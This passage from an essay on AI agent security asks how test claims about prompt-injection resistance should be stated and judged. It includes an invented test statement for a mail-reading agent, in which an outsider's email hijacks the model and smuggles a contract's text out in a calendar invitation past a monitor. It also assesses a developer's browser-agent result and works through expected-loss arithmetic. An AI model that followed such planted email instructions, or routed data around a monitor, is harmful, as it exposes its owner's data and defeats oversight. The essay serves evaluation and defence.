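Companies that buy high-scoring agents may suffer fewer compromises because they are more careful in other ways. A supplier could address this by introducing a new safeguard in stages and choosing at random which customers get it first. If the safeguard lowered the attack success rate in tests, and the first customers then suffered fewer compromises than those still waiting, that would be much stronger evidence that the test measures something that matters.

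In the meantime, researchers can learn from past incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates reported cases of agents causing harm as controlled experiments, then changes a suspected cause to see whether it contributed. The same method could show whether high-scoring agents resist attacks that worked in the real world, but it could not show how often attackers would try them.

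### A security statement for the mail-reading agent

Applied to the company's agent, the requirements might produce the following statement. All of its details and figures are invented.

> An outside firm tested whether an outsider's email could make version 3.2 of the agent send a file from the contracts folder, or its contents, outside the company. All safeguards were on, and the attached record lists the agent's model, seven tools, permissions and monitor rules. The attackers had no account and could not see the company agent's replies, but they knew the monitor's rules and could practise on a separate copy. In each campaign, they could send up to 100 emails and spend up to $500, including wages. Dummy contracts left the company in 1 of 300 campaigns (0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 1.8%). The attackers hijacked the model in 24 campaigns, and the monitor stopped the transfer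 in 23 of them. The same attackers broke a deliberately weakened copy in 31 of 50 campaigns. The successful attack on version 3.2 hid a contract's text in a calendar invitation and worked in 18 of 20 repeats. In version 3.3, the supplier blocked invitations to outsiders, and 20 further repeats failed, but nobody has repeated the 300 campaigns on that version. Reviewers read the source code of all seven tools and found no other serious flaws. They identified 11 ways for the agent to send data out and confirmed that the monitor checks all of them. Nobody tested the company's other servers, attacks by employees or malicious updates to the tools. With the same settings, version 3.2 completed 410 of 500 ordinary tasks (82%), compared with 435 (87%) without the monitor. The firm worked for a fixed fee, had access to the source code and logs, published its plan in advance, wrote new attacks and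 counted every campaign. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or tools, adds permissions or loosens the monitor's rules.

Reporting only the 0.3% would have left out the most urgent finding, which was that before the repair, anyone who knew about the calendar trick had about a 90% chance of getting a contract out. The statement can still cover version 3.3 because the repair only removed something the agent could do.

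### Checking a published claim

Anthropic reports that, with safeguards on, no attack against Claude Opus 5 in the browser succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is one of the strongest published claims about an agent's security.

| Requirement | What Anthropic's result provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Property and policy | Resistance to planted instructions while browsing, not a particular buyer's policy | Partly |
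| Exact system | Opus 5 in Claude Cowork with auto mode on | Mostly |
| Threat model and budget | Attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario | Mostly |
| Evidence for each part | Tests of the agent while browsing, which don't cover its add-ons or servers | Partly |
| Uncertainty and worst cases | Enough detail to calculate that the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% | Partly |
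| Usefulness | Tests of ability on other tasks, which don't show how much legitimate browsing auto mode blocks | Partly |
| Cheating and expiry | Environments kept out of training, but a result from July 2026 for a model that now has a successor | Partly |
| Access and independence | Full access, but a test run by the developer | Partly |

Many security tests neglect to check whether their attacks can break weaker systems. Here, running the same scenarios without safeguards showed that the attacks could, so the result of zero is informative.

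Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. Using professional testers' attacks is an improvement on the internal automated attacker it used to test an earlier version of its browser extension, but the company still chose the scenarios and published the results.

The evidence supports the conclusion that Cowork's safeguards greatly reduced successful attacks of this kind in July 2026. It provides little information about the company's mail-reading agent, which has different tools and safeguards even if it runs on Opus 5.

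### Whether buyers can use such a statement

A buyer might object that a page of conditions is useless. Most companies have no one who can interpret a confidence interval or judge a threat model, and they want to know which product is safer. Two statements with different conditions may not be comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the success rates reported by existing jailbreak tests are hard to compare because the tests use different attacks, graders and scoring rules.

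Security statements are hard to compare across products when they specify different conditions. Suppliers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few standard tests, such as an attack by an outsider with an email address and $500, and adding their own tests to those. Removing the conditions from the statements would hide the differences without making the products comparable.

For a single decision, the conditions are useful. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend choosing measures to suit the situation in which an agent will be released. Suppose the company has to decide whether its agent may read the contracts folder. It expects five campaigns a year like those in the test, and losing the contracts would cost $2 million. Using the test's best estimate and then the top of its confidence interval, the chance of a loss within a year is

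best estimate: 1 − (1 − 1/300)⁵ ≈ 1.7%

upper end: 1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵ ≈ 8.7%

The expected loss is therefore about $33,000 a year on the best estimate and $174,000 at the upper end. If access to the folder saves the company $100,000 a year, the statement doesn't show whether the savings exceed the expected loss. If the company moves its most valuable contracts elsewhere, so that a theft would cost only $200,000, the expected loss at the upper end falls to about $17,000. The company can then reasonably allow access to the remaining contracts if that still saves $60,000 a year.

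The company's estimate of five campaigns is a guess, and real attackers may be better than the testers or have more to spend. Until researchers establish predictive validity, the calculation can't provide a reliable forecast, but it can still show which assumptions would change the decision. Without the valuable contracts, the company could expect 15 such campaigns a year and still come out ahead at the upper end, since the expected loss would be about $48,000.

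A small company may not be able to do this calculation, but its insurer or software supplier could do it for many customers at once. Either would need the attacker's budget, the list of untested parts and the expiry date, which a single security score would leave out.
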